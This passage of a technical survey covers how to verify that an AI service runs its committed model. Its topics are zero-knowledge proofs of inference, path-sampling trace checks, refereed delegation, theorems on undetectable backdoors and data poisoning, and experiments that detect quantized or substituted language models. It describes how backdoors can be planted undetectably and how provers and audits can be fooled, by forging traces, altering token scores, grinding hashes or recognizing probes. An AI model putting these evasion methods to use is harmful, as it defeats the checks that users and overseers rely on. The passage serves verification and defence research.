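Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as its serving engine takes to compute it. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The baselines differ, so these ratios don't show which system is more efficient. Across other published systems, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token and slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, according to Infobae, but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*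 notes that Attestable describes its benchmarks as alpha results.

The speeds don't show how much of a reply each proof covers. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and its main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. Ticong reports that the researchers found no measurable difference in speed when they checked every token of the reply. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and accepts a reply that was cut short as a complete, shorter one.

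Sable's proofs reveal some information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model completely, so Sable suits open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but Anthropic warns that how long a proof takes to produce might reveal something about them.

Security also depends on the software. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol sound. The fast C++ verifier has no such proof, although it agreed with a slower Lean verifier on every test. Help Net Security points out that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code all describe the same system.

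At these prices, an auditor would probably request proofs for only a sample of answers. In the running example, suppose the provider serves an integer model and commits to every answer before learning which ones it must prove. The auditor can then detect every substituted answer it checks, so 29 randomly chosen answers are enough, as calculated earlier, compared with 6,800 requests for the test on text alone. Sable costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, so proofs for 29 requests of that size would cost less than $2. If ordinary customers can also request proofs after receiving their answers, recognizing the auditor no longer helps the provider.

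### Proofs about the model itself

A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced an answer, but not that the model is benign. If the committed weights contain a backdoor, the provider can produce a valid proof for a harmful answer, because the model did generate it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* shows how to prove that fixed private weights achieve a stated score on a public dataset. This stops a developer from reporting another model's results, but a backdoored model can earn the same score if the dataset doesn't contain the trigger.

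Proofs of training address provenance, that is, whether the declared data and procedure produced the weights. They are much further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds to prove one forward pass over 512 tokens for four models with one to two billion parameters each. At 50 seconds per pass, a single machine would take about 3,100 years to cover a trillion training tokens, and that estimate excludes computing and applying the weight updates. For now, a verifier of a large training run could only check a sample of its steps. Even a complete proof would show only that the developer used the declared data, and 250 poisoned documents in that data would still produce a backdoor.

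### Checking a random path

Anchuri and colleagues avoid most of the cost of a SNARK by checking a tiny part of the computation. (Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass take a related approach in CommitLLM, which lets the provider keep its normal serving system and audits committed answers.) The method relies on the *trace*, the list of all activations that the model computes while answering. The activation of neuron j is

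aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ),

where the sum runs over the neurons i that feed into it, wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. The protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier holds a Merkle commitment to the correct weights.
2. The server returns its answer with a second Merkle commitment, to the trace.
3. The verifier sends a random challenge, which selects one output neuron, then one of the neurons feeding into it, and so on back to the input.
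4. The server opens the activations and weights needed to recompute each neuron on this path.
5. The verifier accepts if every recomputed activation matches the committed one.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking a single random neuron. But in their experiments, substitute models usually differed from the reference only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass. A full path always includes the later layers and ends at the prompt, which the server can't change.

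The security argument depends on *trace separation*. Two families of models have this property if, with probability at least 1 − ε_sep over the choice of models and prompt, answers that differ by at least a set amount come from traces that also differ by at least a set amount. Together with a path test that misses such traces with probability at most ε_tst, this gives the theorem described earlier:

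ε ≤ ε_tst + ε_sep.

A second theorem replaces the idealized trace with Merkle commitments and adds only a negligible error. The proof is another reduction, which shows that a server that gains more than a negligible advantage from the change must have opened the same commitment to two different values.

Path sampling cannot meet the theorem's condition that the test catch every trace that is far from the correct one, whoever constructed it. If a server changes one activation in an early layer and computes everything after it correctly, many later activations will differ from the correct ones, but only the changed neuron will fail its check, and a random path will probably miss it. The theorem still holds under the weaker condition that the test catch the traces that substitute models naturally produce.

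### Three levels of soundness

The protocol's guarantee depends on how freely the server can cheat. Anchuri and colleagues add a third level, *strong other-model soundness*, between the other-model and full soundness defined earlier. It covers a server that returns a substitute model's answer but may forge the trace instead of committing to that model's real trace.

The test of other-model soundness compared the traces of two pairs of similar models. The first pair was two image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. Over 176,100 random paths, the smallest average difference in their activations was 0.070. The second pair was the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by about 5%. Their average difference in activations grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

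These results support trace separation, but the language model test used one pair of models and only 25 text sequences. Even for that pair, up to 11% of sequences could plausibly behave differently. The published differences compare a substitute's trace with the activations that the reference model would have produced, but the verifier doesn't know those activations. It can only check whether the claimed activations are consistent with one another and with the committed weights. Quantized copies, the substitutes a cost-cutting provider is most likely to use, remain for future work.

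To test strong other-model soundness, the researchers tried to forge traces by using gradient descent to search for activations that would match a false answer. On the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the smallest difference across about 3.5 million paths was 0.373. They also tried working backwards through a small three-layer network by inverting its matrices. None of 120 attempts came within 0.0001 of the right activations at every layer, but 73% came within 0.1. The result therefore depends on how much rounding error the verifier has to tolerate.

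An attack that came closer to testing full soundness swapped the scores of the most and least probable tokens, then searched for activations that would produce the altered scores. The smallest difference was 0.031. A verifier that had to allow differences of up to 0.045 for honest hardware would have accepted about three-quarters of these paths.

Full soundness for language models remains an open problem because a server can compute every activation correctly and then raise the score of one token so that this token appears to be the model's output. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a random path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting at the altered score. If the verifier always starts from the chosen token, the server can instead alter a neuron in an earlier layer. Anchuri and colleagues prove that checking one path can't guarantee a detection probability above 1/N, where N is the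 width of the widest layer.

At a width of 4,096, a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 MB per path, the proofs would total around 42 GB before duplicates are removed, three times the size of the 16-bit model.

The swap experiment tested a harder task than this attack requires. The simulated server tried to make the entire trace consistent, but a real one can leave a single inconsistency, which will go undetected if the path misses it.

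### Catching repeated cheating

The protocol's main advantage is speed. Committing to the trace of a Llama-2-7B request took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took about 67,000 times as long to generate a proof on the same machine. Checking the protocol's proof took 12.4 milliseconds. A provider could therefore attach a proof to every answer, so a fairly high miss rate is tolerable if the provider cheats often.

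If a single cheat passes with probability 0.9, the chance of catching at least one of 29 independent cheats is

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95.

A provider that replaces thousands of answers to save money will almost certainly fail a check, so the penalties discussed earlier can deter it. But an attacker who alters one important answer still succeeds 90% of the time. If the attacker changes a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, the same 95% chance of detection requires about 12,300 altered answers.

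The calculation assumes that the verifier sends a new challenge after each commitment. A SNARK can replace the challenge with a hash because its soundness error is very small, but doing so here would be dangerous. If a cheat passes once in 100 attempts, a server could privately change an irrelevant part of its trace and recompute the hash until it got a favourable path, which would take about 100 tries. Anchuri and colleagues leave a secure non-interactive version as an open problem.

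### Refereed delegation

In *refereed delegation*, a verifier asks two servers to run the committed model on the same input. This requires neither a SNARK nor trace separation, but at least one server must be honest. The verifier accepts if the servers' answers agree. Otherwise, a referee finds the first step at which their computations differ.

In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, each server commits to its list of activations in a fixed order. Each entry includes a hash of all the earlier activations, so if two entries match, everything before them matches too. The referee compares the servers' entries at the midpoint of the list. If they match, the first difference is in the second half, and otherwise it is at or before the midpoint. Repeating this leaves a single neuron on which the servers disagree although they agree on all its inputs. The servers open the relevant weights, and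 the referee recomputes that neuron to see which server is correct.

For the roughly 50 million activations in the Llama-2-7B test, this takes 26 rounds. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the referee always accepts the correct claim if at least one server is honest and nobody can find a hash collision. Unlike path sampling, the procedure finds even a single altered neuron. It requires two ordinary runs of the model plus the commitments, instead of a proof that takes as much computation as dozens of runs.

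However, both servers have to produce identical numbers. Two honest servers with different chips may round differently, and the referee would then reject one of them. Replacing the model with an exact integer version, like the one in Sable, would remove this problem without requiring a SNARK. It is harder to check that at least one server is honest. If the same company owns both servers, or the same intruder controls them, they can return the same false answer and no dispute will begin.

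## Theorems on when detection is impossible

A valid proof of inference doesn't rule out a backdoor in the committed model. An inspector has to examine the model itself to find one, and several theorems show that this examination can fail even when the inspector has all the weights.

### The undetectability game

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change a few details in a customer's application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

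Formally, a backdoor for a yes-or-no classifier consists of two algorithms. One trains the model and produces the key. The other uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer. This definition is broader than the secret phrase considered so far, because every input can have its own trigger.

Undetectability is always relative to an honest training algorithm. A referee tosses a coin and gives a distinguisher either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, without the key. The distinguisher must say which it received. If it flags honest models with probability α and misses backdoored ones with probability β, the backdoor is undetectable when

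α + β ≥ 1 − (a negligible amount)

for every distinguisher with feasible computing power. Guessing without looking at the model gives α + β = 1, so no feasible inspection is noticeably better than guessing. The limit has the same form as the one set by total variation distance, but it applies only to inspectors with limited computing power.

Goldwasser and colleagues define versions of the game for white-box access, black-box access and statistical queries. In the statistical-query version, the distinguisher receives only averages over the data distribution, such as the model's accuracy. These averages may differ by at most a stated amount between honest and backdoored models.

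### What the 2022 theorems cover

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The backdoor is also *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing many triggered inputs doesn't make someone better at producing new ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove the stronger result that even an inspector who can query both the original and the backdoored model can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Since the inspector could search by sampling ordinary data at random, the two models can differ on only a negligible share of ordinary inputs. Any average of a bounded score must then be almost the same for both, so an accuracy benchmark of any length can't reveal the backdoor. The paper doesn't prove a separate theorem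 for the statistical-query version, but one follows from this argument for the same backdoor.

Unlike this theorem, the white-box theorem protects the attacker from an inspector who reads the weights, but it covers a much narrower class of models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer trained with random Fourier features, a method that picks the hidden layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the output layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard even for quantum computers, an inspector with all the weights and the training data still can't tell the two cases apart. A similar result for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with random weights assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few of many noisy variables, is hard.

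Modern language models have many layers, all of them trained, so neither white-box result covers them.

### Obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training procedure, provided that the developer obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This kind of obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. The resulting backdoor is also non-replicable. A version for language models also needs a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

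Cryptographers have candidate obfuscators based on well-studied assumptions, but they are far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical. The honest model in this game is also obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers have legitimate reasons to obfuscate models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But a regulator can refuse to certify obfuscated models, and the theorem doesn't apply to the models that remain.

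### From computational to statistical undetectability

An inspector with unlimited computing power could defeat the backdoors described so far. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed this limitation for a class of deep networks. They proved that the weights of honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution. If the network's first layer compresses n input numbers into m, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most about

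√(m/n),

up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, this is 0.1. Ignoring those factors and the unstated constants, α + β can't fall below about 0.9 for any inspector.

The theorem has three conditions. The first layer must consist of random Gaussian weights that training never changes. The later layers together must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. Ordinary language models don't have a frozen random first layer, so this theorem doesn't apply to them either.

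The key to this backdoor also does something different. It lets its holder take any input and find a distant one that the model maps to almost the same output, rather than flip a decision. Such a collision could produce a false match in a security system. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find collisions nearly as close, and the key holder's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 construction for random Fourier features has no such guarantee. Although that backdoor is undetectable, an efficient attacker without its key can do better than the key holder.

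The 2026 backdoor uses the hardness assumption for a different purpose than the 2022 proof for random Fourier features. If someone found a fast way to solve lattice problems, the 2022 proof would no longer hold. The 2026 backdoor would stay hidden, but other people might also be able to find collisions.

Statistical undetectability is weaker in one respect. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about √(m/n), which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. In the example, an inspector would learn little from one model but could begin to see a pattern by examining on the order of 100 models from the same developer, each with its own key. If the advantage were negligible, the inspector could not find a pattern by examining any feasible number of models.

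The theorem also changes the meaning of a backdoored model to, essentially, one whose developer knows where a close collision is. Honest models in this class contain close collisions too, but nobody can feasibly find them. Inspecting the weights can hardly show whether a model has a backdoor, because the important difference is in what the developer knows.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use for this. A developer could prove that it trained a model by revealing a collision, which anyone can check with two queries. This wouldn't show that the model is unaltered, because the collision arises in the first layer and the proof would probably still work if a provider retrained the later layers.

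The table summarizes the results.

| Result | Inspector sees | Models covered | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Answers | Any | One-way functions |
| Same paper, white-box | Weights and training data | One hidden layer, random Fourier features | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
| Same paper, white-box | Weights | One hidden layer, random ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard |
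| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Any network obfuscated before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | None |

### A no-free-lunch theorem for poisoned data

Detection can be impossible even when the attacker can only tamper with the training data, and so has less control than the attackers above. Pichler and colleagues treat this case as a hypothesis test. A coin toss determines whether the attacker replaces a share γ of the training samples. Someone else then trains the model in the standard way. The detector receives the weights and some extra clean samples, and must decide whether the attacker replaced any of the training data. Its error e is the average of α and β.

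Detection fails if poisoned samples are too similar to clean ones, so Pichler and colleagues require the total variation distance between the two distributions to be at least d. When d is close to 1, a detector that knows both distributions and sees the training data needs very few samples. If d is 0.999 and the attacker poisons 10% of the samples, 17 samples are enough to bring the average error below 10%.

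The no-free-lunch theorem shows what happens when the detector doesn't know the attacker's distribution. Let K be the number of possible samples. If K is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. If K is finite but large, keeping the average error to e in every case requires a training set of at least about

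N = √((1 − d) × K × ln(1/(2e))).

This holds even if the detector knows the clean distribution exactly and sees the training data instead of just the weights. For MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, K is 256⁷⁸⁴. With d at 0.999 and e at 10%, the formula gives about 10⁹⁴² images, but the real training set has 60,000. Of the datasets Pichler and colleagues checked, only Iris, a small table of flower measurements, has a realistically low bound of about 60.

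The square root has the same origin as in identity testing: a detector that doesn't know where to look learns only from repeated samples.

These enormous numbers are not estimates for real image data, because the theorem asks for a detector that works for every clean distribution, including one in which all pixel patterns are equally likely. Real handwritten digits fill a tiny part of that space, and a detector could exploit this. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors succeed in particular settings, but they conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows these assumptions can work around them. In their toy example with two-dimensional data, the attacker knew which projection of the data the detector examined. The attacker poisoned half of 150 samples without disturbing that projection, and the detector's test gave a p-value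 of 0.24, too high to indicate poisoning.

They also prove that detection is possible when K is small enough. A detector with average error e exists if

e > 2K × exp(−2Nγ²d²/K²).

At the same 10% poisoning rate, distance and error as before, about 27,000 training samples are enough for ten possible values and about 3.8 million for 100, so the condition soon becomes useless as K grows.

For larger K, the alternative is to restrict the attacker. Suppose an algorithm can learn from clean samples alone to recognize data from any attack on an agreed list, about as well as if it knew the attack. Then a detector with the training data and enough clean samples can perform as close as desired to one that knows both distributions. To use this result, an auditor must justify the list of attacks, just as the auditor of a served model must justify the class of adversaries its guarantee covers.

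### When the trigger is random

A defender can also wait until an input arrives and ask whether that particular input activates a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game about a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
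3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share μ of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and must say which.

The defender can read the whole function but has no trusted copy of f. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the clean and backdoored cases could look identical to the defender. For example, suppose each function answers 1 on a single input and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that answers 1 on it, then backdoor f by moving the 1 to a random input. In both cases, the defender would see the same kind of function and the same kind of input. The game rules out this strategy by drawing the trigger after the attacker has fixed f.

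With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × μ)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the *VC dimension*, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. It measures how flexible the class is, and it also determines how many examples a learner needs.

The proof gives a defence based on learning. The defender trains a new function on a modest number of answers from the function it received, then uses the new function to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the received function's answer. A rare backdoor is unlikely to appear in any one sample, so the new functions tend to reproduce f instead of f*. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a μ of one in a million, the proof's bounds give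 a false-alarm rate of at most 1% and a miss rate of at most about 2%.

Unlike with random probes, where rarity helped the attacker, a rare trigger helps the defender here because the attacker has to reveal the trigger to use it. For a large neural network, though, the VC dimension is typically at least on the order of the number of weights. With 7 billion weights, μ would have to be far below one in 7 billion for the theorem to guarantee anything better than guessing.

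The general defence also takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues ask when an efficient one exists. An efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learner in the same procedure. They prove that the reverse doesn't hold in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function, and conjecture that it doesn't hold without one either.

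Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an answer at a "leaf". If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at least 20 questions deep at most 0.1% of the time. An attacker who may change the tree's answer on only one input in 2⁴⁰ needs a leaf at least that deep in either the original tree or the altered one. A defender who flags any input that reaches such a leaf has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate of at most 0.1% each. The check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and requires no learning.

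If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, even when the backdoor changes the answer on only one input. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether much shallower circuits are defendable. Neural networks can imitate circuits, so a defence for all networks is unlikely. However, a trained network may have enough structure to allow one, as decision trees do.

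### What a trusted copy changes

In all of these games, the inspector must decide where a model came from without comparing its weights with a clean original. If the verifier has a trusted copy and can read the loaded weights, comparing digests exposes any change, however well the attacker has hidden its purpose. This is consistent with the undetectability theorems, which concern the search for hidden behaviour, whereas a hash comparison only tests whether the weights are identical.

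An inspector with a trusted copy of the original model has to compare its weights with those of the model being checked. Comparing answers to inputs of the inspector's own choosing isn't enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem applies even to an inspector who can query the original. The auditor in the running example is in this position if the provider adds a well-hidden backdoor. However, the attacker has to send a triggered input to use the backdoor, and a verifier who replays that request on the trusted copy can see the difference without having known the trigger.

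None of this helps if the trusted copy is itself backdoored, or if the developer releases a legitimate update. Comparing the update with the old version shows that the weights have changed. The inspector must still decide whether the change is harmful, and the theorems apply to that decision.

Verified training could in principle rule out a backdoor inserted by the company that runs the training, but it would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and the algorithm. In the white-box constructions of 2022 and 2026, the attacker follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The verifier can supply the randomness, the trainer can prove that it sampled correctly, or several servers can generate the randomness together, provided at least one is honest. They note that this works when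 the customer specifies the whole procedure and buys only computing power. It is much harder when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise, as almost every user of a commercial language model does.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong results on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses P to compute x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results, in which u cancels out. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating the procedure 101 times with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer reduces the error to about 1%, without the user finding out which inputs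 P gets wrong.

The same idea can protect a model that is accurate on average but wrong on inputs the attacker cares about. The defender replaces a suspicious input with random inputs that look like ordinary data, on which the model is probably right, and combines the model's answers. This defence needs only query access to the model. Its strict security definition requires the result to be nearly the same, in total variation distance, whether or not the original model had a backdoor. A looser definition for numerical predictions allows the results to differ by a small fixed amount on each input.

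Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan are authors of both the 2022 and the 2024 papers, and the results are compatible. The 2024 theorems make no assumption about the structure of the suspicious model, but they make strong ones about the task:

- If the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs, the defender can produce a complete clean model.
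- If the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can produce a clean answer for one input at a time, which takes less computation.

The model must also be accurate on ordinary data, which the defender can test with labelled examples. The paper proves that no such defence works for every data distribution, so some assumption about the task is unavoidable. The defence must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could just train one.

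The 2024 paper's threat model is almost the reverse of the one used by Christiano and colleagues, in which the attacker chooses the data distribution and the trigger is chosen at random. In the 2024 paper, the attacker chooses the input but doesn't control the data distribution. This is closer to the case of a fraudster who wants a particular tax return approved, the kind of attack the paper opens with.

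Simpler ways of cleaning a model have weaker guarantees. A defender can add random noise to the input several times and average the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this works for numerical predictions if the task is smooth enough and the defender knows how far a triggered input can be from the original. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs larger changes to the input. A defender can also train the model a little further in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can prevent this by converting any network into one about three times the size that computes the same function and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged.

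Nobody has shown that the tasks given to language models meet the conditions of the 2024 theorems. The structure of addition lets a user split one question into random ones, but no one knows how to do this for a request to summarize a contract or review a program. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. If they do, the cleaned system will answer some inputs differently from the original, which makes it a new reference model.

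## Controlled experiments with altered models

Few tests have a proven miss rate against common alterations of ordinary models, such as quantization or light fine-tuning. For these alterations, the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter a model themselves, run a test on it and count the errors. Because they know which models they altered, they can measure both the miss rate β and the false-alarm rate α, which auditors of live services can rarely do.

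### Probes near decision boundaries

Early experiments used image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier's *decision boundary* is the set of inputs on which its two most probable classes tie. Changing the weights shifts the boundary, so a picture near it may change class while a typical picture keeps its class. B3IT applies the same idea to tied tokens.

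*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) considers a company whose image classifier runs on a device it no longer controls. An attacker changes the weights without knowing which images the company uses as probes. The company sees only the class the device returns for each image, and it flags the device if any probe changes class. Le Merrer and Trédan made the probes by adjusting the pixels of ordinary images just enough for some of them to cross the classifier's boundary between two classes.

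The researchers altered three small handwritten-digit classifiers in one of four ways: quantizing the weights, setting small weights to zero, retraining on 300 images, or embedding a watermark. Fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed class after any of these alterations. On one network, 79% of boundary probes changed class after small weights were set to zero, and 86% did after watermarking. If the probes respond independently, a 99% chance of detection requires seven probes when each has a 50% chance of changing class, and 459 when each has a 1% chance.

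The fifth alteration was a backdoor. Images made of random black and white pixels changed class about 45% of the time, compared with 5% for ordinary images. If the images respond independently, a set of ten random images would miss the backdoor less than 0.3% of the time, and a set of ten ordinary images would miss it 58% of the time. The probes missed very small changes. When the researchers zeroed only the weights below 0.004, one network's accuracy changed by 0.02 percentage points and no probe changed class.

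Le Merrer and Trédan assumed that an unaltered model always gives the same answer, which rules out false alarms, and they did not measure how often false alarms occur. The assumption is least safe for probes near a decision boundary, where rounding differences between chips can change how a picture is classified, just as an alteration can.

In *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, Bai, He and colleagues (2024) placed probes where several classes meet. If K classes tie exactly and an alteration is equally likely to favour any of them, the predicted class stays the same with probability 1/K. A single probe therefore detects the alteration with probability 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. The measured rates were lower for the subtlest alterations. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one probe detected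 35.7% of changes aimed at a single image when it was placed where two classes meet, and 65.2% when it was placed where ten meet.

The paper also has a theorem that sensitivity grows with K, but it measures sensitivity as the entropy of the original prediction. That entropy is the same whether or not anyone has altered the model, so only the experiments support the detection rates.

With five probes and enough classes, the test detected all six kinds of alteration every time. Each rate comes from 1,000 tests, with 100 random selections of probes on each of ten altered models. This covers only ten different alterations of each kind, so detecting all ten still leaves a miss rate of up to 26% plausible. The test again flags any changed class, and the main results don't include a false-alarm rate.

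Bai and colleagues tested an adversary that had 1,000 probes made by the same method as the verifier's. The adversary trained the altered model to classify these probes as the original model did. Detection with those probes fell to zero, but with probes the adversary had not seen, the detection rate of a single probe fell by only about 10%. They conclude that adaptive attackers are ineffective, but the experiment covered only two kinds of alteration, one dataset and one evasion strategy. Their threat model also allows a provider to recognize probes, and such a provider could evade detection without retraining the model.

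### Telling a quantized copy from its text

Cai and colleagues tested whether text alone reveals that a provider has replaced a language model with an 8-bit copy. They generated 10,000 training texts from each version of four models and trained classifiers to tell the original's texts from the copy's. Across 32 combinations of model, 8-bit format and classifier, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same type of classifier had reached about 98% in earlier work on telling different models apart.

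These accuracies apply to single texts. A classifier with a true accuracy of 51% would label 51% of the copy's texts as quantized and 49% of the original's. An auditor could tell those rates apart with about 6,800 texts, as in the running example. The experiment therefore rules out a test of this kind that uses a small number of texts, but not one that uses thousands.

Asking a model to identify itself also failed. The models usually named their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision produced a reliable answer. A system prompt that told the model to claim another identity usually worked, although some models occasionally contradicted it.

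Cai and colleagues conclude that methods relying on text alone are limited, especially against subtle or adaptive substitution. They consider log probabilities stronger evidence where providers return them. Replay with a shared seed also needs no special hardware and can catch most 4-bit copies within a few hundred tokens.

### A test for providers that watch for audits

Zhu and colleagues designed their rank-based uniformity test for a provider that may treat auditors differently. Wang and colleagues, who ran it as a competitor to their own test, used this procedure:

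1. The auditor sends the provider an ordinary user's prompt, once, and receives one answer.
2. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt on a local copy of the reference model.
3. The auditor scores all 101 answers by how highly the reference model ranks their tokens.
4. The auditor records where the provider's answer falls among the other 100, breaking ties at random.
5. After 100 prompts, the auditor tests whether these positions are evenly spread.

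An honest provider's answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so all 101 positions are equally likely. The auditor can therefore set the threshold without a sample of honest providers. This holds only if the provider uses the same prompt and decoding settings as the local copy.

Combining the prompts can hide a substitution. If a substitute's answers always fell in the lower half of the ranking on half of the prompts and in the upper half on the rest, evenly spread within each half, the combined positions would look uniform. An ordinary cheaper model is unlikely to behave this way, but an adversary who knew how the score was computed might try to train one that does.

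### Testing the choice of tools

AgentProv, the tool-choice test by Wang and colleagues, uses neutral questions, such as a request to schedule a meeting. The auditor asks 20 such questions 50 times each, shuffling the order of the tools, and adds up the squared differences between the rates at which the served and reference models make each choice.

To set the threshold, the auditor randomly shuffles the labels "served" and "reference" among the answers to each question 1,000 times and recalculates the total each time. The test flags the provider if the real total exceeds 95% of the shuffled totals. If both models have the same distribution of choices, the labels are interchangeable, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 5% for any number of samples. Like the theory behind the rank test, this bound holds only when the distributions are identical, so it does not apply to an honest provider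 whose configuration differs slightly.

Wang and colleagues compared three tests at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the number of cases each test flagged. In the rows with added instructions, the weights were unchanged.

| Comparison | Cases | *Model Equality Testing* | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 630 | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| A model and itself | 36 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
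| System prompt of one space | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| System prompt of about 5 tokens | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| System prompt of about 50 tokens | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Added safety instructions | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Added instructions for an agent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 8-bit copy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit copy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three tests detected every complete substitution, so the first row does not help an auditor choose between them. They differ mainly in how they respond to added instructions. Wang and colleagues count every flag raised by added instructions as a false alarm. If the provider had promised to add nothing to the prompt, the same flags would be correct detections, and AgentProv would perform worst. AgentProv flagged only one of the 15 comparisons with added system prompts, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The comparisons involved only five models, and even if they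 were independent, a rate of up to 28% would remain plausible.

AgentProv used 1,000 queries per endpoint to get its perfect score on different models. With 100 queries, it detected 66% of the pairs when the auditor asked 20 questions five times each, and 92% with ten questions asked ten times each. When very few queries are available, it is therefore better to ask fewer questions and repeat each one more often, although repetition may also make an audit easier to recognize.

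Besides the imitation by fine-tuning described earlier, the researchers tried to evade their own test by instructing cheaper OpenAI models to behave like more expensive ones. The most detailed instructions included examples of the expensive model's choices on other questions. The test flagged both substitutes every time, and the examples moved them further from the reference. Simple instructions therefore failed for two pairs of models, but this does not show that every imitation would fail.

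### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

A model's mistakes can also help identify it. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts on which the reference model repeats the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one. One probe asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and the stored answer is 126 °C. The adversary is a relay that controls the model, the decoding settings and any hidden prompt. The auditor sees only text but can query the developer's official service.

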